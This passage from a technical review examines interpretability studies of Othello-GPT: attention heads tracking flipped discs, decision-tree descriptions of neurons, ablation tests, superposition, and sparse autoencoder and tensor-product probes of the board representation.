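The last row follows from the rules of the game, since a flipped disc belongs to the player who made the move. Maar compared this kind of translation with the heads' weights by passing each direction through a head and examining the output. The results for colours largely matched his expectations, but the output for whether a disc had flipped was more surprising. The "flipped" direction had the largest effect on the heads' colour output. Different heads also handled different regions of the board.

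Maar reports that the attention patterns are almost the same from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games. If so, a head's attention can't depend on when a particular disc last flipped. The head gives less weight to distant moves, whatever happened in them, and a recent flip stands out because its signal is stronger. Lin similarly found that heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 had fairly constant attention patterns, while the signal they carried changed sharply when someone had played B4.

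The variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026. This is small compared with an attention weight of 0.3, but the weights at each position add up to 1, so over 59 moves they average about 0.03. Some heads could therefore respond to the content of a game more than the variance suggests.

### D3 at position 19

The D3 example shows how attention and L1N1411 work together. Black had captured D3 at position 16, but before the attention step in layer 1, the network still represented the square as white, or "theirs".

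The table shows how a weighted sum could correct this. The weights, the signal strengths and the records for positions 15 and 17 are invented. Positive numbers count towards "mine", which means black at position 19.

| Source | D3 recorded as | Label at position 19 | Weight | Signal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 18 | white | theirs | 0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Position 17 | white | theirs | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
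| Position 16 | black, just flipped | mine | 0.20 | +5 | +1.00 |
| Position 15 | white | theirs | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Stream before attention | white | theirs | | | −0.20 |
| Total | | mine | | | +0.10 |

Three of the four earlier positions give the wrong colour, but the flip outweighs them. If the flip's signal were only +1, the total would be −0.70 and D3 would stay "theirs".

White's move at position 19 then captures D3. With D3 now marked as "mine", L1N1411 can detect the line up to C2 and mark D3 as flipped and "theirs". Within one layer, the reading for D3 has gone from "theirs" to "mine" and back to "theirs". Comparing D3's owner only before and after the layer would miss both changes.

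*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a similar example in a smaller network, using learned features instead of probe directions. At move 8, one feature in the third layer's attention output represents the state of six squares. One head copies a disc's owner from move 6 without changing the label, and another copies three discs from move 7 and swaps their labels. The first head also adds that move 8 has just flipped a disc. These three sources account for only a small part of the feature's activation, but most of the other sources carry the same or nearly the same information. This redundancy appeared even though the researchers trained the network without dropout. They speculate that the network makes some illegal moves when information from outdated boards outweighs the newer evidence that should correct it.

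### How close the approximation comes

In the 64,000-game test, Maar reduced the heads' input to the average residual stream plus the "mine", "theirs" and "flipped" directions. The probe's readings then matched the original readings for 81.8% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% in places. When Maar kept only "flipped" of the three directions, they matched for 76.8%.

On a board with 30 discs, 81.8% agreement means about five or six discs are read differently. How impressive that agreement is also depends on how much of the input Maar kept. Three directions for each of 64 squares, plus the average, could span up to 193 of the stream's 512 dimensions, and keeping that many random directions might also preserve some of the colours. The result for "flipped" alone is more striking, because it needs at most 64 directions and comes within five points of the full version.

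The "mine" and "theirs" directions have a stronger effect on the edge of the board, possibly because discs there flip less often. An opponent can capture an edge disc only along the edge, and can never capture a corner disc. When a disc has not flipped recently, the heads have no recent flip to copy, so they must use its recorded colour.

Maar mistakenly left out the direction for a newly placed disc, and including it might improve the agreement. He compared only what the probe read from the attention output and did not run the rest of the network on the reduced version. The approximation has therefore not been put through the kind of test that the flipping neurons failed.

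## Decision trees fitted to every neuron

Maar wrote down a family of rules and then looked for neurons that matched them. Singh and colleagues instead started with each neuron and used an algorithm to find the facts about the board that best predict its activation, so they didn't have to guess the rule beforehand. They see this as extending the work of Lin and her co-authors, whose large-scale search covered only patterns that make a move legal.

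### Fitting a tree

The algorithm describes each position with 320 yes-or-no features. Of these, 192 record whether each square is mine, theirs or blank, 64 record which square the last move filled, and 64 record which discs that move flipped.

A regression tree predicts a neuron's activation through a series of questions about these features. Training starts with all the positions in one group and splits them by the question that best separates high activations from low ones. It then splits each resulting group the same way, up to four questions deep. Each final group is called a leaf, and its prediction is the average activation of the training positions in it. A tree of this depth has at most 15 questions and 16 leaves, so it can use only a small fraction of the 320 features.

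Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games, or about 350,000 positions, and required at least 50 positions in each leaf, so a pattern that occurs in fewer than 50 positions cannot have its own leaf. They also varied the number of games from 60 to 30,000 and found little improvement beyond 6,000. For that comparison they used binary trees up to eight questions deep, which predict only whether a neuron is on (above a tenth of its maximum activation).

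### From a tree to a rule

Take an invented neuron that responds to two lines on the diagonal from C0. The table shows its tree, with one row per leaf.

| C0 blank? | D1 theirs? | E2 theirs? | Fourth question | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | | | | −0.04 |
| yes | no | | | −0.10 |
| yes | yes | yes | F3 mine? yes | 0.71 |
| yes | yes | yes | F3 mine? no | −0.12 |
| yes | yes | no | E2 blank? yes | −0.15 |
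| yes | yes | no | E2 blank? no | 0.84 |

To turn the tree into a rule, the program first divides the leaves into "on" and "off". It uses Otsu's method, which picks the cutoff that leaves the least variance within the two groups. Here the cutoff falls between −0.04 and 0.71, so two leaves are on. The program joins the answers leading to each of these leaves with AND, and then joins the two results with OR:

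(C0 blank AND D1 theirs AND E2 theirs AND F3 mine) OR (C0 blank AND D1 theirs AND NOT E2 theirs AND NOT E2 blank)

A square that is neither theirs nor blank must be mine, so the program shortens the last two conditions to "E2 mine". The rule is now two board patterns, one that flanks two discs and one that flanks a single disc.

The lookup tool uses these rules in reverse. Given "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", it returns every neuron whose rule is true under those conditions, including the one above. It would also return a neuron whose whole rule was "C0 blank", since that is also true. The neurons it returns should be active when the pattern is present, but they may also be active in many other positions.

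Otsu's method divides a tree's leaves even when the tree predicts almost nothing, so a rule from a low-scoring tree is unreliable. Singh and colleagues don't explain how the tool handles a condition that the query doesn't specify. If L5N1393 has a missing fourth condition, as Nanda suspected, the tool might not return that neuron for the three-square query.

### Simpler models

Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two simpler methods that used the same 320 features. One was lasso regression, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum and penalises large weights, so most become zero. A weighted sum is badly suited to an AND because each condition adds the same amount whether or not the others hold.

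Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, the best weighted sum gives these predictions:

| Conditions that hold | Actual activation | Best weighted sum | Tree with three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The weighted sum has an R² of 3/7, or 0.43, even though it uses exactly the right features. With four conditions, its R² would be 4/15, or 0.27. The tree's R² is 1 in both cases.

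The other method, RIPPER, learns a list of AND rules that predict whether a neuron is on. It can express the same kind of logic as a tree, so it is a tougher comparison than lasso. The trees scored higher than lasso on R² and higher than RIPPER on F1.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether each method picked out the features that a neuron reads according to its weights. They compared the neuron's input weights with five probe directions per square (mine, theirs, blank, flipped and just played) and kept the features whose cosine similarity was more than two standard deviations from the mean. For example, if this gives six features and a tree uses five, with four on both lists, the tree has recovered 4/6 of the reference features. The Jaccard index divides the shared features by all the features on either list, which gives 4/7. Trees did best on both measures. This is useful evidence because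 the trees were fitted without using the weights. However, the weights are an imperfect reference, since overlapping directions had misled Nanda about neurons in layer 4.

### Testing for a second copy of the board

This comparison would also miss features if the network stored a second copy of the board in other directions, because a neuron could read that copy instead. To look for a second copy, Singh and colleagues first trained a linear probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 other games, and Cao and colleagues later measured 99.40% at the same layer. A probe that separates three states relies on two directions, such as "mine minus theirs" and "blank minus theirs". Singh and colleagues removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, which they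 describe as random. They conclude that the representation is unique.

The 33% figure is surprisingly low. Blank squares make up about 47% of the board on average over a game, so a probe with no information could beat 33% by always predicting "blank". A probe that could only distinguish blank squares from filled ones, and picked each disc's owner at random, would get about 73% right. To lower accuracy to 33%, removing the two directions would have to erase even the distinction between blank and filled squares. Perhaps Singh and colleagues weighted the three states equally when scoring the probe, in which case 33% would be chance. Otherwise, something may have gone wrong when they trained the second probe.

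Even if the result is right, it rules out only a second linear copy, because the test would not have detected a nonlinear one.

Lee and colleagues later found that the directions for different squares share a common structure, so they are not entirely separate. They built a probe from one vector for each square, one for each state, and a shared map that combines them. It reads the board with 99% accuracy, using about 58% as many parameters as separate linear probes, and they could recover the separate probes' directions from it. The probe describes the same representation more compactly, so it does not contradict the claim that there is only one.

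### How many neurons the trees describe

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) have a tree with an R² above 0.7. Singh and colleagues call this "roughly half". The trees work best in layers 5 and 6, where earlier work had found many of the neurons that detect legal moves.

The 913 neurons in this one layer outnumber the 610 board-pattern neurons that Lin and her co-authors found in the whole network, but the 610 had to meet a much stricter standard. Each needed an F1 above 0.99, while an R² of 0.7 allows many mistakes. For example, if a neuron is fully on in 5% of positions and fully off in the rest, a tree that misses about three in ten of the "on" positions but never wrongly predicts "on" has an R² of about 0.7.

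Singh and colleagues interpret the weaker results in layers 0 to 4 as a sign that these layers build the board in a more distributed way. Another possible reason is that the trees are given the correct board, while a neuron in layer 1 takes its input from an unfinished one, on which some discs still have the wrong owner. The neuron could follow a simple rule about that unfinished board and still look irregular when compared with the true one. Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the probes' readings of the network's own board, and these performed about as well. This second explanation is therefore less likely, although probes can also be wrong about early layers.

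### What four questions leave out

A board pattern that flanks k discs has k + 2 conditions. Four questions are enough to check a pattern that flanks one or two discs, but not one that flanks three or more. As a result, 428 of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal do not fit on a single path through the tree.

A neuron might be on only when C0 is blank, D1, E2 and F3 are theirs, and G4 is mine. The tree can check the first four conditions but not the fifth. If G4 is mine in half of the positions that pass the four checks, the leaf predicts half the full activation for all of them, and R² is about 0.5. The neuron would not be among the 913, even though it follows an exact rule. R² would fall much less for a neuron that covers every line along the diagonal, because short lines are more common than long ones.

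The limit also affects short patterns if they lie in different directions. Suppose a neuron responds to the diagonal (C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine) and also to the row (C0 blank, C1 theirs, C2 mine). When C0 is blank and D1 is theirs but E2 isn't mine, the tree needs three questions to rule out the diagonal. It would need two more to check C1 and C2, for a total of five.

Another limitation is that no single feature records whether C0 is a legal move, so a tree can only determine this from the squares. A corner has 18 patterns that could make it legal, more than the tree has leaves. If legality were a feature, a tree would need only one split to describe a neuron that was on exactly when a corner was legal, but with the 320 features available, that neuron might score poorly.

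Singh and colleagues say their trees may miss long AND conditions and continuous quantities, so 913 may undercount the neurons in layer 5 that follow rules. But some trees may also score well for the wrong reason. For example, a tree that checks whether certain edge squares are full could accurately predict a neuron that tracks the move number, even if the neuron doesn't read those squares.

Zhang trained wider layers to stand in for the MLPs of the six-layer network for the 6×6 board, and described the units of those layers using trees with up to ten questions in a row. In the second-to-last layer, 74% of the units that Zhang counts as interpretable needed five to ten questions. If the 8×8 network is similar, a limit of four questions could exclude many neurons in the later layers, where Singh and colleagues found the most.

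### Replacing neurons with their trees

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the trees capture what the neurons contribute to the rest of the network. For neurons with an R² above 0.7, they replaced the activations with the trees' predictions, first in one layer and then in more, working either forwards from the start of the network or backwards from layer 6. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and the KL divergence from its original output stayed low.

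When they instead removed the same neurons or set them to their average activations, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The network therefore depends on information from these neurons, and the trees preserve enough of it to keep the network working. Maar's failed test of the disc-flipping neurons changed a different part of the network:

| Test | Neurons with a description | Other neurons | Result |
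|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, Singh and colleagues | removed or averaged | left running | sharp drop in accuracy |
| Replacement, Singh and colleagues | replaced with trees | left running | accuracy stays high |
| Keep-only, Maar | left running | averaged | mostly no better than averaging every neuron |

Neither project replaced the described neurons with trees while also setting the other neurons to their average activations. That would be a much harder test of whether the descriptions are enough. In the replacement experiment, 1,135 neurons in layer 5 and all the attention heads still ran normally, and they could supply whatever the trees left out.

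Singh and colleagues also left layer 7 intact. If that layer trims high logits to a common level, as Lin and her co-authors suspect, it could hide errors in the trees. Suppose the real neurons bring a legal move's logit to 9.8 and the trees bring it to only 9.2. If layer 7 lowers anything above 8.56 to 8.56, the final logit is 8.56 in both cases.

The trees also had better information than the neurons they replaced, because they used the true board. In an early layer, this could give the network correct facts about discs whose owners it had not yet computed. Replacing the neurons might therefore preserve the network's accuracy, or even improve it, without reproducing what the neurons do. Trees based on the probes' readings would be a fairer substitute. Singh and colleagues had fitted such trees but did not use them in this experiment.

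Of the two results, the low KL divergence is more convincing, because top-K accuracy overlooks large changes in the probabilities of legal moves.

### Removing the neurons for one pattern

The second intervention tests individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that would make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the centre of the board. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control, and used the lookup tool to find the neurons for the target pattern.

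They then set these neurons to zero in two groups of positions from 500 games. One group contained the target pattern but not the control, and the other the reverse. They zeroed the same neurons in both groups, so a larger effect in the first could not come from zeroing more neurons. If the neurons respond only to the target pattern, zeroing them should lower the move's probability only in the first group.

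The table shows the average drop in the move's logit and probability, and how often the probability fell below a given share of its original value. Each ratio is the target figure divided by the control figure.

| | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Ratio | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 2.2 | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
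| Drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Below 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 3.1 | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 3.9 | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

The 48 squares exclude the 12 that surround the four starting discs. The intervention worked less well on those 12, possibly because they share more neurons. Singh and colleagues report results both with and without them, but the figures for all 60 squares are the fairer summary because they excluded the 12 after seeing the data.

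According to the abstract, the effect is "5-10 fold" stronger for the target pattern. Only the rows for the 5% and 1% thresholds reach that range, and only for the 48 squares. Across all 60 squares, no ratio reaches four, and the average loss of probability is less than twice the control's.

On average, the loss in logit for the control was 45% of the loss for the target, so the neurons promote the move partly regardless of which line makes it legal. Setting a neuron to zero does little if it was already close to zero, so many of the removed neurons were probably active in the control positions too. This is expected if some neurons respond to several lines that make the same move legal, since the lookup tool would return such a neuron for either pattern.

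Even with the target pattern, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability in about 71% of cases across all squares. With eight equally likely legal moves, its logit would have to fall by about 2.4 to leave 10% of that probability and by about 4.7 to leave 1%. Singh and colleagues take the difference between target and control as evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe, but they acknowledge that the incomplete effect suggests they are missing other mechanisms.

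The same experiment shows how much error top-K accuracy allows. Singh and colleagues give three examples of how the logit of a legal move on D1 can change. The last column is calculated by assuming eight equally likely legal moves and a starting logit of 8.56 in every example.

| D1's logit after removal | Still among the top K? | Share of original probability left |
|---|---|---|
| 4.05 | yes | 1.3% |
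| 2.60 | yes | 0.3% |
| 1.61 | no | 0.1% |

In the second example, D1 has lost more than 99% of its probability and is only slightly ahead of illegal squares with logits of about 2.26, but the prediction still counts as correct. Across all 60 squares, top-K accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points with the target pattern, even though more than a quarter of the moves had lost at least 90% of their probability.

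### Trees in later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the original network. Cao and colleagues cite the tool and the finding that these neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, but they did not rerun the analysis. In the closest extension, a 2026 thesis, Zhang used a different network and about 700 features, including earlier moves, the directions of flips and the number of legal moves.

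Zhang argues that the scores for the original neurons stop at an R² of about 0.8 largely because single neurons mix several meanings, and points out that many of the new units reach an F1 above 0.99. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because Zhang also used more features, deeper trees and a smaller board, and predicted whether a unit was on, not how strongly it was activated.

Zhang also balanced the examples so that each unit was on about as often as it was off, which can raise F1. Suppose a unit is on in 1% of all positions, and a tree detects 99% of these but also predicts "on" in 1% of the others. Its F1 would be 0.99 on a balanced sample. On all positions, half of its "on" predictions would be wrong, and its F1 would be 0.66.

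The results by layer seem to contradict the earlier finding that later layers are easier to describe, but they depend heavily on the cutoff.

| Layer | Units analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

The share falls with every layer under the stricter cutoff, but under the looser one it falls until layer 3 and then rises. Zhang cautions that most of the trees behind this rise are too deep and complicated for a person to understand. The shares for the first layer cover only the 258 units that were active often enough to analyse, while Singh and colleagues counted all 2,048 neurons in a layer.

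To find out what limits the trees, Zhang compared them with random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. For 70.9% of the units that replace the MLPs, both a single tree and a forest had an F1 above 0.9. Only the forest did for 13.3%, and neither did for 13.1%. Zhang concludes that missing features are the main problem, but these figures suggest that more complex combinations of the existing features matter about as much. Zhang's conclusion fits better for another set of units, trained to reconstruct the residual stream, where only the forest passed 0.9 for 7.7% and neither did for 20.0%. Both methods could use ten questions in a row, so the comparison does not show how much worse the trees do when limited to four.

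Finding the right features is probably harder in other games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses a partly formal language to describe learned features in a chess network, with terms for pieces, neighbouring squares and lines across the board. The researchers checked these descriptions by hand and found that some patterns required more abstract concepts than the usual chessboard descriptions provide.

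## Neurons with several meanings and the sparse features proposed instead

In layer 5, 1,135 of the 2,048 neurons have no tree with an R² above 0.7. Zhang attributes such gaps largely to polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated conditions. The usual remedy is to describe directions from a learned dictionary instead of individual neurons. But people call quite different kinds of neurons "polysemantic", and not all of them need a remedy.

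### What "polysemantic" can mean

Many of the 610 board-pattern neurons that Lin and her co-authors found respond to several patterns that make the same move legal. Whether such a neuron has several meanings or one depends on whether we list its patterns separately or describe them together as "C0 is legal along this diagonal".

Other neurons may serve several moves. Lin found that some squares have a second layer 0 neuron that pushes strongly against "blank" when someone plays there, but also responds to other squares. In the later layers, the best candidate is L5N1393, which raises D1's logit a little as well as C0's, but nobody seems to have checked whether it is ever active when D1 is a possible move.

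Some neurons still have no known description. L1N1845 and L1N865 push several squares below A4 towards "theirs", but Lin did not work out what activates them. They may follow a rule that she would have found with more time.

The 1,135 neurons in layer 5 could be any mixture of these, because the trees were limited to four tests in a row. A neuron that responds to one short line for C0 and another for H7 can need six tests, so it may score as badly as a neuron with one long condition or one that follows no rule.

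Deeper decision trees, with "C0 is legal" among their features, would show which of the 1,135 neurons have a description. The output weights would then show whether a neuron promotes one move or several. Until someone does both, the share of these neurons that serve unrelated purposes could be anything from none to all.

### More features than dimensions

The standard explanation for neurons with unrelated meanings is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage and colleagues. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions. For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

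d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two.

| Features present | Stored vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
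|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature present alone is recovered exactly, two present together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, they interfere in about 5% of the cases where any is present, compared with 57% if each is present half the time.

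Neither coordinate has a single meaning. The first rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, so a neuron whose activation followed it would look polysemantic, even though each feature has its own direction.

### Whether Othello-GPT needs superposition

Othello-GPT does not seem to need superposition to represent the board, since the board's 124 directions fit easily into the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Adding 60 directions for the square just played, 60 for flipped discs (corners never flip) and 60 for the move logits brings the total to only 304.

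There are 960 patterns that can make a move legal, more than the residual stream has dimensions. The stream doesn't have to store them, because a neuron can detect a pattern and write only to the logit of the move it makes legal.

Heavily overlapping directions would also be a bad way to store the board. Every square is always mine, theirs or blank, so 64 of the 192 possible facts about squares are true in every position, and their directions would interfere all the time. The patterns are much rarer. If eight moves are legal and each has one or two patterns, about 1% of the 960 patterns are present.

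A network may still use superposition where it doesn't need it. Lee and colleagues took their linear probes for the board and kept only the k most important combinations of directions. Accuracy was 85% with k = 80 and reached 99% only with k = 120, close to the 124 the board would take up without any sharing. However, they did not retrain the reduced probes, and a probe they trained to be compact from the start reached 99% using 104 numbers computed from the stream. The network's code for the board therefore seems to contain only a little overlap.

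Smaller Othello networks may have less room to keep their features separate. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* studies a network that plays on the full 8×8 board with a stream of only 128 dimensions. The 124 board directions would nearly fill that stream, so the network probably has to overlap some of its features. Results from it may not carry over to the original network.

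### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions from the mixed activations. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard version:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the network's activation vector, and f lists the activations of the SAE's own units, of which there are usually many more than x has dimensions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is either off or positive. Each column of W_d is one unit's direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by f, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

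‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a constant λ times the sum of the units' activations. A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of W_d must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate.

This penalty also shrinks the activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising the sum of fᵖ and lowering p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, the sum approaches a count of the active units, so the penalty is only slightly larger for strong activations than for weak ones.

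The original penalty also favours units for common combinations of square states, even if the network represents the squares separately. Suppose "D1 theirs" and "E2 mine" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are true. Two separate units would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. One unit for the combination would reconstruct the vector equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The lack of a "D1 theirs" unit in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network has no such feature.

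### What SAEs found in Othello networks

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Research Report*, used SAEs and found only 9 of 180 board features, which are presumably the three states of each of the 60 playable squares. In the online discussion, one participant reported up to 30 accurate units from an SAE on a middle layer of their own Othello network. They counted a unit as accurate if its AUROC was above 0.9, where AUROC is the probability that the unit is more active in a random position with the feature than in one without it. Other readers questioned the quality of the network and suggested that combinations of units might represent the board even if single units did not.

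*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a much more positive account. It reports units for the current move, the owner of a square, blank squares and legal moves. According to the paper, these include every type of feature found in earlier work. But it may not have found every feature of each type, and it doesn't count how many squares have a unit.

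Its units are also not very sparse. Each dictionary has 1,024 units, about 75% of which are almost never active. In the later MLP layers, the number active at once sometimes approaches 128, the width of the network. Any vector of 128 numbers can be written exactly with 128 suitable directions, so using nearly that many units does not simplify the vector much. The researchers think they probably set the sparsity penalty too low. They interpret each unit from the 2,048 positions (out of 1.2 million) where it is most active, so their descriptions could have the same problem as Nanda's first description of L5N1393.

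Karvonen and colleagues used the original Othello-GPT and proposed two scores for how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures the board. In both, a unit counts as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum.

- Coverage takes each fact about a square, such as "D1 theirs", and finds the single unit that matches it with the highest F1. The score is the average of these best F1s.
- Board reconstruction first finds, for each fact, all the units with a precision of at least 0.95. In new games, it predicts that the fact is true whenever any of these units is on, and it compares the resulting board with the real one.

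Coverage and board reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose D1 is theirs in 1,000 positions, and ten units are each on in a different 100 of these and nowhere else. Each unit has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. Coverage would be 0.18 for this fact, but board reconstruction would get all 1,000 positions right.

Cao and colleagues applied these scores to SAEs with 8,192 units each, trained on the residual stream after layer 5. For eight types of SAE, matched to have roughly 220 units active at a time, reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Coverage reached only about 0.5 in their wider search, but they explain that it could not exceed 0.667 because the formula divides by 192 facts but leaves out the 64 about blank squares. A coverage of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an average best F1 of about 0.75 on the other 128 facts.

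We can recover most of the board by combining the units of the best SAEs, but the best single unit for a given fact is often only moderately accurate. We would expect this if many units represent combinations of squares. It also makes the result from Huben and colleagues less surprising, since they looked for single units. But 220 active units is more than three times the number of squares on the board, so a list of them would be a long description of one position.

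### Units that change the output

Zhang tested whether the units affect the moves that the 6×6 network predicts. Among the units that reconstruct the residual stream, the share with an F1 above 0.99 falls from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last. The share also falls with depth among the units that replace the MLPs.

In the clearest experiment, the last move was on square 32 (squares are numbered 0 to 35). Zhang swapped the activations of two units in layer 0, one for a last move on square 32 and the other for a last move on square 18. After the swap, the total probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

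An edit to the board worked less well. Zhang zeroed nine units in layer 4 that respond to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while zeroing an unrelated unit had no such effect. But the probability of the moves that were legal only with the disc in place fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%. The same kind of edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. All of these experiments used a single game.

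Zhang also removed the least active units from the layers that replace the MLPs to see how many the network needs for about 99.5% accuracy. In layer 1, 205 of 820 units were enough, while the last layer needed 800 of 3,151. Only two of those 800 had descriptions with an F1 above 0.99, and fewer than two thirds had one above 0.90.

These units also may not correspond to parts of the original network. Zhang trained them to predict the next move while keeping few units active, with no term for reconstruction error. A replacement layer could therefore compute something different from the original MLP, as long as the predictions stayed good. Accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the intact network. Zhang concludes that the units without good descriptions reflect the network's own representations, but some of them could be products of the training method.

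### Whether SAE units beat neurons

Nobody seems to have published a test that scores SAE units and neurons from the same Othello network in the same way. Zhang compares the new units only with neurons in the original network, and does not report tree scores for the 6×6 network's 3,072 neurons. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, conclude that SAEs are better than linear probes at separating features that combine several facts, but this conclusion does not cover neurons.

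Neurons might do well on board reconstruction. A neuron that is active only when C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine identifies two discs with high precision. Layers 4 to 6 have neurons for about three quarters of all such patterns, so together they might recover much of the board. We can't treat the SAEs' reconstruction F1 of 0.938 as an advantage over neurons without knowing the neurons' score.

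A fair test would also have to account for the different numbers of SAE units and neurons. Coverage picks the best unit for each fact, and the best of 8,192 candidates will tend to score higher than the best of 2,048, even if the typical candidate is no better. The inputs also differ, because an SAE on the residual stream can use everything the network has written there so far, while the neurons in one layer carry only what that layer computes. Training the SAE on the neurons' activations and comparing equal numbers of units and neurons would be fairer.

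### Squares and owners as separate parts

Both a list of neurons and a list of SAE units treat "C0 mine", "C0 theirs" and "D5 mine" as three separate items. But the first two share a square, and the first and last share an owner. The probe that Lee and colleagues built from shared parts, called a tensor product probe, can capture this kind of structure. Its reading for square s and state c is:

reading = r_s · (B f_c)

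In the compact version, r_s is a vector of 52 numbers for the square, f_c is a vector of two numbers for the state (mine, theirs or blank), and B is a 52 × 2 matrix computed from the residual stream by a linear map. Of the three, only B changes between positions. The state vectors are easy to interpret, since one dimension mostly separates blank from occupied and the other separates mine from theirs.

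Most of the probe's saving in parameters, from 98,304 to 56,582, comes from removing a redundant direction for each square. Separate probes use three directions for each of the 64 squares, but two are enough and would take 65,536 parameters. Sharing structure between squares accounts only for the remaining drop to 56,582, or about 14%. The compact probe may also lose a little accuracy. When Cao and colleagues trained both kinds under the same conditions, it got 99.20% of squares right, compared with 99.37% for the separate probes.

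The square vectors are better evidence of shared structure. For a given square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. Some of this could come from the game, since neighbouring discs often have related colours. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing the network's activations with a random vector for each square and state. The distances then explained 24% of the variance, and 3% with randomly coloured boards.

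The network's code for the board therefore seems to reflect which squares are close together, which a description of any single direction would leave out. If the neurons used this structure, one rule might describe many of them. But Lee and colleagues did not study how the network uses it, and they do not claim that the network itself keeps squares and owners separate. Lin and her co-authors also found that L1N421's rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, so a shared code for squares does not guarantee shared rules. The method also requires a researcher to know in advance which parts to look for, which is easy in Othello and much harder in language.

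### A direction for illegal moves

Cao and colleagues looked for a feature even less tied to particular squares, whether the last move broke the rules. They took 800 games and replaced a move with an illegal one, keeping the earlier moves the same. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5, at the position of the changed move, to detect whether the move just played was legal. Board-pattern neurons, by contrast, help determine the next move.

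One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.942. A second probe also had to identify why a move was illegal: the square was occupied, the move flanked nothing, or it would have been legal only for the other player. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64. This is surprising because occupancy is one of the first things the network computes. The low score may be because the square has a disc on it after the move whether or not it was occupied before, so the probe needs a trace of the earlier board.

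The directions for the three kinds of violation all have negative cosine similarities with each other. Cao and colleagues say this makes sense because a move can belong to only one kind, but the result also follows partly from how they calculated the directions. They subtracted the average of the four class directions (legal and the three violations) from each one, so the resulting four must sum to zero. Any four vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, whatever they represent.

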